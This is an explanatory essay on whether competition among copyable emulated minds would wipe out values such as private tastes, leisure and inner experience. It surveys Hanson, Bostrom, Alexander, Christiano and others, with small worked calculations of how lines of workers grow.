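# Whether market competition selects against values that do not affect output

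## Emulated workers, market selection and four kinds of value

Market selection is the process by which workers, firms or investors that earn or reinvest more than others gain a growing share of resources. Economists have long used it to explain why firms that waste money tend to disappear. Since the 1990s, some economists and philosophers have applied it to people's values, and several of them warn that unrestrained competition could eliminate much of what makes life worth living. Their warnings mostly concern a kind of worker that does not yet exist, a human mind running as software that anyone with access to the file could copy.

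Many human values seem to have no bearing on work. One contract lawyer loves string quartets and another loves techno, but their clients get the same contracts from both. Such a value is output-neutral, meaning that it does not change the quantity or quality of the goods or services its holder produces. Competition may still affect output-neutral values, because they can change what a worker costs to run, what happens to the profit, or how other people treat the worker.

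### Emulation and copying

An emulated worker, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how engineers might make one without understanding how minds work. They would need a good enough model of each small unit of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, and a record of how one person's units connect. Running the models together should then reproduce the original brain's outward behavior. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing why the program works.

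*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only needs to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This distinction matters for values because anyone who emulates a lawyer's brain for her legal skill also copies her taste in music, her daydreams and her opinion of overtime, since nobody knows how to separate these from the skill.

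Emulation requires recordings of activity in a living brain, a map of the brain's wiring, and a running model connected to a real or virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring maps only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. In September 2026 a new map of the male fruit fly's nervous system prompted many online demonstrations in which virtual flies seemed to play video games. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map shows how many connections there are between neurons but not their exact strengths or delays, and several of the demonstrations relied on an added trained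 controller. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Claims about an em economy are therefore deductions from economics and from what is known about people.

Those deductions depend on ems being cheap to copy. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train. An em's brain state is a file, and loading that file onto a second computer creates a second worker who has all the skills of the first and can start at once. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a population of freely copying uploads (the older word for ems) could double in days or less.

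### Why free copying would push wages down

Hanson's argument starts with an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. When somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, which depends on whether its wages will cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she will agree even if the copy has to repay a loan for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so copying stops only when the growing supply of lawyers has pushed the wage down to her minimum.

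Very few lawyers need to think this way, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. The wage for contract law then falls to near the lowest that any capable lawyer among them will accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of that one person. The wage no longer depends on the lawyers who may find it intolerable.

Hanson later gave the resulting wage as a sum, which Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* reports. When manufacturers can make em computers quickly, the wage for a type of job falls to

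wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a small premium,

where the premium is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Training that costs a million dollars adds ten dollars to the price of each worker if the trained em makes 100,000 copies. For popular jobs the hardware is nearly the whole of the wage. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that wages would barely cover the cost for an em to exist, and that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

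Several things could hold wages up. Governments could restrict copying or set a minimum wage. A family of copies could agree to limit its own numbers, much as a software company keeps its price above the cost of one more download. Technical progress could also raise what each worker produces faster than new workers arrive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI systems able to do human work. Epoch AI thinks progress might keep wages stable or even raise them for a time, but expects scarce land and energy to push them down in the long run. Bostrom argues that resources can't keep pace with a freely copying population, because the population grows exponentially, while even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of time. Hanson still expects total wealth to rise, with much of the gain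 going to people who own capital.

Hanson doubts that people's values would stay fixed as wages fell, because each round of copying favors whoever is willing to be copied again. If values did stay fixed, wages might stop falling before they reached subsistence, since few people today would agree to be copied into a life at that level.

### What selection requires

That last step is an argument from natural selection, which depends on certain conditions. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Anything that meets these conditions can evolve, whether it is a molecule, an animal or a population. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made the third condition more precise in *Conditions for Evolution by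 Natural Selection* (2007). Offspring must inherit the trait itself, but they need only resemble their parents more closely than two individuals picked at random resemble each other.

Ems would easily meet all three conditions. The people who become ems would differ in what they want, and their copies would inherit those wants almost perfectly. Bostrom notes that an em could check a copy against the original several times before running it. Ems would succeed unequally whenever some wants left them more money for copying than others.

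Natural selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Neither takes food from the other, but the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population. Faster reproduction is enough, even if every individual has the same number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that always split in two, one every day and the other every second day. If they start in equal numbers, the faster type outnumbers the slower by 32 to 1 after ten days.

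Growing faster is the market equivalent of dividing faster, and growth depends on profit and on what the owner does with it. High output guarantees neither profit nor growth. Suppose one em sells work worth 110 and costs 90 to run, while another sells work worth 100 and costs 80. Both make a profit of 20, but money put into the cheaper em grows by 25 percent a round, compared with 22 percent for the more productive one. Even a profitable em may not multiply if its owner spends the profit elsewhere. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) point out in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* that the firm with the lowest unit cost need not grow fastest, because firms differ in how much of their profit they invest.

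Holm and colleagues measure such processes with an equation due to George Price, which also gives an exact sense to the claim that selection acts on a value. Let *z* be the strength of some value in each line of workers (a line being one em and all its copies), and let *w* be the line's share of the population after a round divided by its share before. Then the change in the population's average *z* is

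Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E′(Δz).

The covariance term measures selection. It differs from zero only if lines with more of the value tend to grow faster or slower. The other term is the average change in the value within lines, weighted by their new shares, as when ems grow more cynical with age. A value is subject to selection if it changes how fast its holder's resources or copies grow. Economists have worked out more exactly which investors keep a share of wealth in the long run, but the covariance is enough to identify which values competition can act on.

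### Four kinds of value and four channels

Some values affect a worker's output, such as pride in careful drafting, honesty with clients and eagerness to try new methods. Competition selects directly for or against these values, depending on what customers will pay for. The other three kinds of value are harder cases.

A private taste is a preference about how to spend one's own income or free time that has no bearing on how one works. Inner experience is whatever an em feels while it works, such as enjoyment, boredom or a tune running through its head, though it may feel nothing. Hanson concedes that some people will doubt whether an em feels anything, but replies that it must at least act as if it does. A leisure preference is a willingness to give up income for time off. Unlike the other two, it normally reduces how much work gets done, unless the rest makes the remaining hours more productive.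 Hanson therefore lists leisure, along with new copies and new skills, among the investments a successful lineage might make.

A value of any kind can become visible to selection through four channels.

Some values change the quantity or quality of an em's **output**. A preference for leisure usually does this, as do all values expressed in work.

A value has a **running cost** if satisfying it uses computing time, memory or energy. Hanson imagines uploads who are comforted by living among familiar-looking trees and houses under an artificial sun. Simulating this scenery costs money, and he expects selection to remove "frills" that do not pay for themselves in long-run productivity.

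Some values affect **reinvestment**, either by changing how much profit goes into further copies or by changing how willing the em is to be copied. According to Hanson, ems who are too reluctant to copy themselves end up with a smaller share of the wealth and the population. Those who copy themselves wildly because they enjoy the company gain numbers at first but lose out later, because the extra copies do not earn enough to cover their costs. Attitudes to death also affect copying. Some copies would be likely to run out of money and lose their hardware, but would be very profitable if they succeeded. An em who regards that ending as death will refuse the gamble, while one who regards it as like forgetting what happened at a drunken party will take it. Hanson expects selection to favor ems who take the second view.

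**Treatment by others.** Lenders, customers, employers or governments detect the value and respond to it. Hanson predicts that investors would look for candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, since those candidates are the most likely to repay. Detection might be easy because an em's mind is a file, and Bostrom suggests that auditing firms could verify a claimed attribute by inspecting it directly. He also stresses that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine which types do well. Treatment by others can therefore select for or against a value, even one that has no other effect on the world.

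### Four lines of workers

A small calculation shows how far these channels can separate workers who are equally good at their jobs. Suppose that four lines of ems each start with one worker. In every round each worker sells output worth 100. Making the copy is free, so the only expense of an additional worker is one round's running cost, and each line puts whatever it has not spent on itself into running workers in the next round. A line's growth per round is then

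(price of output − private spending) ÷ running cost.

Line A costs 80 per worker and reinvests all its profit. Line B costs 81, because its members keep up a private daydream that uses a little computing time. Line C costs 80 and differs from A only in the music its members like. Line D costs 80 but spends 5 of its profit of 20 on private pleasures.

| Line | Running cost | Private spending | Growth per round | Workers after 100 rounds | Share of all workers |
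|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reinvests everything | 80 | 0 | 1.250 | 4.9 billion | 43.6% |
| B: daydreams | 81 | 0 | 1.235 | 1.4 billion | 12.6% |
| C: likes other music | 80 | 0 | 1.250 | 4.9 billion | 43.6% |
| D: buys pleasures | 80 | 5 | 1.188 | 29 million | 0.3% |

At constant prices, A outnumbers B by about 3.5 to 1 after 100 rounds and outnumbers D by about 169 to 1, while A and C stay equal in number. Every worker in all four lines does the same work to the same standard, so the values that distinguish the lines don't affect output. Selection still works against two of them, the daydream because it raises running costs and the pleasures because they reduce reinvestment.

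The size of the effect has little to do with how important the value is. B's daydream might be the best thing in its members' lives, and it puts them at a disadvantage of 1 part in 81. D's pleasures might be trivial. A line of workers with a preference for leisure would fare worse than either if it spent one hour in ten away from work on hardware that still costs 80. It would sell only 90 per worker, and A would outnumber it by nearly 38,000 to 1.

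The outcome also depends on who else is competing. B's share of the total rises from 25 to about 25.4 percent over the first nine rounds, because D is falling behind faster than B is. B's share starts to drop only when D has become too small to matter.

C keeps up with A only if nobody who can detect its taste in music cares about it. A lender who disliked that music and charged C an extra 1 per worker each round would put C in the same position as B. Customers could also cancel B's disadvantage if they enjoyed dealing with daydreamers and paid B 101.25 instead of 100.

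The price cannot stay constant, because billions of additional workers would drive down the price of what they sell. A and C would keep adding workers until it fell to 80 and they no longer made a profit. While the price is high, the costly values lose only share. D's line grows from one worker to 29 million but becomes a negligible share of the total. When the price is below 85, D can no longer spend 5 per worker and still replace itself, so its numbers fall. B's numbers fall when the price is below 81. At 80, A and C hold steady, B halves about every 56 rounds, and D halves about every 11 if it still spends 5 per worker.

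If D's members spend a quarter of their profit on pleasures, rather than a fixed sum, their spending falls to zero along with the profit, and the line survives at its existing size. Its members still want pleasures but cannot afford them. B cannot save money this way, because its daydream is part of the cost of running each worker.

A value that selection does not act on directly can still disappear by chance, if the few people whom everyone copies happen not to hold it. It can also disappear through disuse, as Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* when he compares the vestigial structures of digital minds to the lost feet of whales. Or it can disappear because it accompanies another trait that selection acts against. Holm and colleagues separate this indirect effect from direct selection by estimating how each trait affects growth when the others stay the same.

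## Scenarios in which competition removes what humans care about

Several writers have described futures in which competition eliminates play, art, love or even consciousness, although nobody wants that. Most discuss human values in general, without distinguishing those that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage from those that don't. They propose different mechanisms, and some of the losses they predict depend on more assumptions than others.

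In his 2004 essay on human evolution, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He says the past record may have been luck, and even a reliable trend could end once conditions change. He offers two scenarios of how it might end, without claiming that either will happen. He sees no strong reason for or against assuming that future conditions would favor them, but he wants readers to be less confident that things will turn out well.

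### Uploads that outsource their minds

In the first scenario, researchers learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds, called modules, and connect them to modules from other people's minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. Instead of doing its own accounts, an upload buys time from Arithmetic-Modules Inc. It hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine its goals and manage its life. Over time the economy fills with combinations of modules that no longer resemble human minds.

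Bostrom compares uploads that would rather do their own thinking to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and he expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them. These uploads lose because they do necessary tasks inefficiently, which affects their output and their running cost. The comparison can mislead by suggesting that having a hobby puts them at a disadvantage.

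Suppose a worker costs 80 per round to run and sells output worth 100, but spends one hour in ten on its own accounts. If it bought the accounts from a module for 4 and worked during the free hour, it would sell about 111 at a cost of 84. Starting from equal numbers, a line of workers who did this would outnumber a line that kept its own books by about 286 to 1 after 100 rounds. A line that loved arithmetic as much as the bookkeepers do, but still bought its accounts, would grow exactly as fast as the other outsourcers, because competition penalizes only doing the sums.

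The scenario also depends on outsourcing being cheaper, which Bostrom admits it might not be. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both may need an executive module tailored to them. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. Economists have long studied a similar question, which is why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Bostrom mentions that literature as relevant but does not apply it.

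His conclusion that such a world might contain no conscious beings further assumes that the new combinations of modules are like corporations and the separate modules are like pieces of brain. Corporations and states are complex and capable, he observes, but people generally assume that they feel nothing beyond what their members feel. Nor does anyone think that a neurosurgeon harms a brain module by removing it to help the rest of the brain work better. If both comparisons hold, the society is very rich and, in his word, "uninhabited". Consciousness disappears only because it belonged to a type of mind that cost too much, which is a case of the indirect selection that Holm and colleagues distinguish from direct selection. The loss would not follow if combinations of modules can be conscious, or if consciousness itself performs a useful function.

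### A world of nonstop work

In Bostrom's other scenario, everyone stays conscious but loses most of what they enjoy. He lists humor, love, games, art, sex, dancing, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport among the things people do for their own sake. Future competition might instead reward "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

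Almost everything on the list takes time, and much of it needs equipment or other people, so output and running cost explain this loss too. The scenario is therefore more about losing activities than losing tastes. An em who longs to dance but never does costs no more to run than one who never wanted to, provided that the longing doesn't distract it. Competition could eliminate dancing but leave the wish to dance, which might be worse for the em than losing both. The scenario also assumes that play does not improve people's work enough to cover its cost.

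Bostrom warns against taking comfort from the fact that people today prosper while spending a great deal of time on these activities, because human behavior is far from what selection would favor under modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, and hardly anyone does. Selection has had little time to change this because human generations are long, but it can already favor groups with unusual attitudes to children. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women averaged nine children each in a 1953 study. Ems that copied themselves within days could undergo the equivalent change very quickly.

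Slow adjustment to modern conditions cannot fully explain art and play, because people already engaged in them in the Pleistocene. Bostrom considers whether they work as costly signals, like the peacock's tail. Only a fit bird can grow an extravagant tail, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of fitness. Dancing, jokes and poetry may likewise advertise health, intelligence or wealth. If so, a value that takes up its holder's time would also bring some benefit, because others would treat the holder better.

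He gives three reasons to doubt that this would save them. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Second, there may be easier ways to prove the same thing, as when a lender asks for bank statements and ignores the applicant's Rolex. Third, a display may have no value in itself. For example, competing chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, publicly destroyed vast amounts of accumulated wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

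Even without mates to attract, ems could still have reason to display to employers, lenders and friends. The objection that easier forms of proof could replace display assumes that auditors could read a mind, but engineers could make ems without understanding how minds work. An auditor might still learn a good deal by running a copy of an em and testing it. But the same tests would reveal tastes that the em could otherwise keep private, and others could then act on them.

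### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake. He says others could outcompete them in two ways. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. He regards the falling share as a disaster too, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes.

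Eudaemonic agents, like the daydreamers in the earlier example, would lose only share until the price of work fell too low for them to replace themselves. They could die out sooner if somebody took what they owned. Bostrom notes that strict property rights might confine the damage to resources these agents did not already own, but he doubts that a free market would reliably protect them. Powerful competitors might rob them or obtain favorable laws, and some of the agents' descendants might come to want other things. Many people might like such agents to exist in the distant future, but each would be tempted to leave the expense to everyone else.

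His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. A smaller power that tried this would fall behind rivals that cared only about productivity. That reasoning applies only to values that take resources to protect, so a country would not need a singleton to keep, for example, its taste in music.

### Workers chosen by investors

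Bostrom returned to both scenarios in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), part of which appears online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). Investors have a much larger role in the book than in the essay. They own or hire the workers and decide whom to copy, so competition among investors shapes the workers' values. They could copy people who willingly work for subsistence wages and would even donate any surplus to their owner. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, objected that workers near subsistence would have almost nothing to donate. On that view, investors need only find people who accept copying at low wages, and what those people would buy if they were rich is irrelevant to them.

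Investors could also avoid paying for most of their workers' rest. Bostrom suggests that they might erase a tired em at the end of the day and replace it with a rested copy saved earlier. The copy might remember a long holiday, although it would live for only a day. Investors could spread the cost of that one holiday over millions of copies, so an em that needs long holidays would be hardly more expensive than one that doesn't. This would not suit jobs such as writing a book, where the worker has to remember what it did the day before.

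In the book, owners could adjust ems' moods directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so ems' happiness would depend on which mood makes them most productive. People today rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom thinks this is a poor guide to workers whose moods somebody else selects. The em economy could be close to a paradise if the best mood for most jobs is joyful eagerness, but it could be worse than having no such workers at all if the best mood is an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Competition would select moods for their effect on output, so it could favor a good mood as easily as a bad one. If several moods were equally productive and equally cheap, owners would have no financial reason to choose a miserable one.

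Pleasant surroundings might also survive, because virtual palaces and beaches are fairly cheap. A participant in the reading group replied that ems who care about such things would lose to ems who don't and who put all their mental capacity into the job. Another answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being overly distracting. They disagree about whether enjoying a view uses attention that the work needs. If it does, the taste for views is not output-neutral, because it makes ems less productive.

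Bostrom also gives more weight to saving. He imagines clans that start with some property. Some spend it, some multiply until their members are poor, and others save while limiting their numbers. If nobody redistributes or steals the property, the clans that save the most come to dominate the economy, like "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". Because this works entirely through reinvestment, a clan of poets would keep up with a clan of accountants if both earned the same return and saved the same share of it.

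### Alexander's race to the bottom

The extreme case is an advanced economy without any conscious beings, which Bostrom calls a Disneyland with no children. The blogger Scott Alexander reached a firmer conclusion than Bostrom in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He was "pretty sure" that Malthusian competition among minds able to edit themselves and each other would necessarily remove everything that is not "directly maximally economically productive", including love, family, art and hobbies.

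Later that month, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) collected examples of systems that make everyone worse off but that no participant can safely leave. Moloch is a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps such systems going.

One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 while the others get $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too. Another example is an island of rats who make art. When the population outgrows the food supply, one sect gives up art and spends the time searching for food. Fewer of its members starve, and after some generations there are no artists left.

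*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* quotes a general principle from *Meditations on Moloch*: when competitors for X can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value, the ones who make the sacrifice do well and the others eventually disappear. This is true of values that stand in the way of X, but not of a value whose sacrifice would not improve X, such as a preference between two kinds of music that cost the same.

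Alexander's examples also involve more than one mechanism. The filter costs money to run, and art takes time the rats could spend finding food. In a third example, the pressure comes only from other people. The citizens of an imaginary country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone complies, although they all hate the system. Rules like these could suppress any value that people can detect, whatever its effect on production.

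Alexander's claim about unproductive values requires each of them to put its holder at a disadvantage, however small. Arguably every taste does, because a mind has to store and process it. The pace of selection would then depend on the size of the disadvantage. The daydreamers' disadvantage of one part in 80 halved their line about every 56 rounds. With a disadvantage of one part in a million, each halving would take about 693,000 rounds, or 1,900 years if a round lasts a day. Alexander allows a million years for the last unprofitable principles to disappear, which is enough time for more than 500 such halvings. Over shorter periods, larger differences between workers would determine which ones multiplied, and those workers would pass on their slightly disadvantageous tastes too.

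*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behavior, and that making people even 5 percent less selfish would improve the outcome. This might save the lake, because the farmers choose whether to run their filters. It would do less for the artistic rats, who can die out even if no other rat wishes them harm. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the pessimism to a model of nearly perfect competition, in which anyone who refuses to sacrifice something for more strength loses to someone who will. He points out that actual kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break. His objection is weaker for an em economy, where easy copying would bring competition much closer to that model.

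### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson predicts that a desire for more descendants would replace the values that competition removes. Selection favors creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants in the long run. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that they should therefore have beliefs and values "behaviorally-equivalent" to accurate beliefs and a desire for many descendants, at least in the environments where selection acted on them. Humans behave this way through a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. Hanson expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants.

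Hanson's prediction about behavior requires only that behavior is inherited and that some lineages grow faster than others, mainly through reinvestment. He expects it to hold under very different institutions. If mobs punished anyone who broke their norms, selection would favor pleasing the mob, and if a government controlled reproduction, selection would favor gaining influence over the government. Nobody has to consciously value having descendants for this to happen. Two lineages that act alike in every situation they meet will grow equally fast, even if one thinks constantly about descendants and the other loves its children and enjoys hard work.

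Hanson expects selection to favor creatures that explicitly value having descendants, because environments vary. Habits that produced many descendants in one setting may fail in another, as the desire for sex does where people have contraception. A creature that knows it wants descendants can work out a new way to have them. This argument is plausible for creatures that often face unfamiliar conditions and can predict the results of their actions. It is less plausible where conditions are stable, or where calculating the effects on remote descendants takes more effort than following a good habit.

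Changing environments also give less support to the prediction than Hanson suggests. A creature could deliberately pursue descendants as a means to something else, such as filling distant galaxies with music. It could revise its plans just as well as a creature that wanted descendants for their own sake, and it would grow as fast if it were patient enough to put off the music.

Hanson uses the color purple to warn people against thinking that they are winning at evolution because something they like is spreading. Suppose someone's efforts make purple more common. If purple does little to help that person's other traits and habits reproduce, and those traits and habits reproduce less than their rivals, the efforts will eventually stop and purple will probably decline. His example concerns people who pay to promote a color, but someone who buys purple curtains instead of equally priced green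 ones has just as much left for descendants. Even a creature that valued descendants above everything else would need some way to choose between the two colors.

In a later note to the same piece, Hanson allows that there may be many equilibria, including some in which maximizing reproduction also serves other values. He thinks such equilibria might be hard to maintain for long. The only way out he sees is for a strong government of the whole civilization to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He rejects this option because a civilization that stopped changing might slowly rot.

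### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. This is stronger evidence than an imagined economy, but farming had a large effect on output, so we can learn little from its spread about tastes that would have had equally little effect on the output of farmers and foragers.

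According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage could prevent an evolutionary future. With a strong defensive advantage, a community could ignore its competitors because they could not conquer it. If nothing else could prevent such a future, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

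Someone who gave each of these an even chance would put the overall probability at one in eight. Assadi wants to show that a person needs very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility, and he does not defend any particular figure.

The product alone does not give the chance that people stop making music, which also depends on how much making music reduces a worker's output, whether it makes up for any of that reduction, and how long the difference lasts. None of these writers estimates those quantities. Bostrom uses his scenarios only to show that a loss is possible, which a scenario can do by describing conditions that would lead to it.

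Assadi acknowledges that practices that look uncompetitive are common today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. He suggests that technology has been changing too fast for selection to eliminate such practices, since a practice that gives an advantage at one level of technology may not at the next. If technological change slowed or stopped, the same practices could stay advantageous for a very long time, and even a disadvantage of one part in a million might eventually matter.

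## The argument that agents with any values can compete equally well

Some writers argue that agents who plan far enough ahead can compete equally well whatever they ultimately want, so competition would not select against their values. Alexander's artistic rats die out because they go on making art while their rivals search for food. A rat that could plan several generations ahead might instead postpone the art and search for food as hard as its rivals, so that its descendants could make art once they had the island to themselves.

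### Gather first, spend later

The argument starts with an agent that wants something in the distant future, such as a galaxy full of music. Almost anything of this kind takes energy, matter and space, so the agent will get more of it if it controls more resources when the time comes. Until then, its best strategy is to increase its resources as fast as possible. The same is true of an agent that wants a galaxy full of paperclips. If the two start with equal resources and abilities, they will save, copy and fight in the same way until one of them starts using its resources to make what it wants. Selection acts only on differences in growth, so it favors neither agent before that point.

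In the example of the four lines of ems, line D fell behind because its members spent 5 of every 20 they earned on private pleasures. Suppose a fifth line, E, enjoys the same pleasures but doesn't care when it has them. E reinvests everything for 100 rounds, as A does, and then spends one round's profit on pleasure. At constant prices, it has 4.9 billion workers by then and can spend about 98 billion, roughly 127 times what D spent in all 100 rounds.

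The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in 2013. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) quotes his conclusion that "what natural selection selects for is patience." Patient investors accumulate more wealth than impatient ones. People who care about the distant future may also have more children as a way to influence it, or may use their political influence on institutions that will outlast them. Christiano expects that after a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people will be those who cared at the start about what would happen at the end. Preferences about one's own near future would have lost most of their influence.

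On Christiano's view, the desire for descendants that Hanson predicts is only one long-term aim among many, and selection can't tell them apart.

Agents with different values have clearly not competed equally well in evolution so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, animals do not plan backward from distant goals. They follow drives such as hunger and lust, so evolution could make them reproduce only by giving them drives that lead to reproduction. Second, parents and organizations cannot reliably pass on their values. A child is a very inexact copy of its parents, and a charitable foundation that hires new staff slowly takes on the values of the people available for hire. Christiano's argument therefore applies only to agents that plan from their goals and can create successors who share those goals.

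Ems would meet the second condition much better than people do, because people differ in self-control and investors could choose to copy those with more of it. An em would not, at least initially, be better at planning than the person whose brain it copies, since it would have the same drives and the same trouble resisting them.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, worked through an extreme case. Two neighboring civilizations start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that use the material of each new system to build more probes and launch them at the next.

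Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians' purpose would barely slow them down. A probe already has to carry an AI system, astronomical observations for navigation and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Instructions to produce welfare at the end might add one part in a billion to this, and could be as short as an order to obey later messages from home. Data storage might be only a small part of a probe's mass, so he suggests that the instructions might slow it by about one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and the uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

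These are guesses about machines that nobody has designed, but the conclusion could hold even if they are far off. If the slowdown were one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

With endless room to expand, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually be fatal, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. But the universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies away, so probes launched from here could only ever reach those within some billions of light-years. The race therefore ends before such a small disadvantage can add up to much. Mutation would not change the outcome much, since a probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors.

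To keep up, the Eudaimonians have to behave like Locusts for most of the race. They can't stop to build happy worlds in a system that could still launch useful probes. They also need the self-control to keep postponing what they want, although self-control might be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

A more general version of the claim appears in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is about competition between humans and AI systems that do not share their aims. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning money, knowledge, power and anything else useful for many different ends. People also use "strategy-stealing assumption" more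 broadly for the assumption that agents with one set of values can gain influence as effectively as agents with any other, by using the same strategies.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then ignore it and follow that strategy. Because both players have the same moves available and an extra mark on the board never hurts, the first player would always win too. Both players can't win, so no such strategy exists. Nobody has proved that competition over the future resembles this. Christiano calls it an assumption, and he explains in the discussion under his post that he meant something to assume for the sake of argument.

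Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the idea, complained in the same discussion that people use the term for two different claims: that humans could gain a similar amount of influence, and that gaining it would lead to an acceptable future. The second claim is much stronger, because it also requires that people can still get what they care about after gaining that influence.

### Wants that cannot wait

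Whether agents with different values can compete equally well depends on when they want those values satisfied. An em that wants its distant successors to have a thousand years of holidays can postpone them all until the competition is over, but an em that wants to rest this evening can't postpone that without giving up what it wants. The same is true of an em that wants to be comfortable now, or to enjoy its work while doing it.

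Christiano handles this by considering only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. An agent that cares less about the long term than its rivals starts with a smaller share of long-term influence, but he thinks this happens only once and the competition then continues as before. Dai called this "too glib" because people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term all along, and by then they could have lost much of what the universe had to offer. Christiano replied that he also worries about people who neglect the long term, and about those who hand their resources to an AI system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

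Patience therefore protects a desire for future leisure much better than a desire for leisure now. It does less for private tastes, which mostly don't need protection even in a completely impatient em.

The argument also requires that E eventually stop gathering resources and start spending them. Once the price of work has fallen to 80, line E still has a huge number of workers but no profit. It can buy pleasures only by running fewer workers, and if it diverts 1 percent of its revenue every round, it shrinks by half about every 69 rounds while A holds steady. E can enjoy what it has gathered without disappearing only if something stops the competition, or if it owns safe property that keeps producing income without further investment. Otherwise E can never start spending without dying out, and everyone keeps working indefinitely, which is the end state Bostrom fears.

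### Workers and owners

An agent does not have to gather resources itself. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labor from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard provides the labor, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be unable to compete at almost any kind of work. But human values might still compete if humans could direct the labor of more capable workers.

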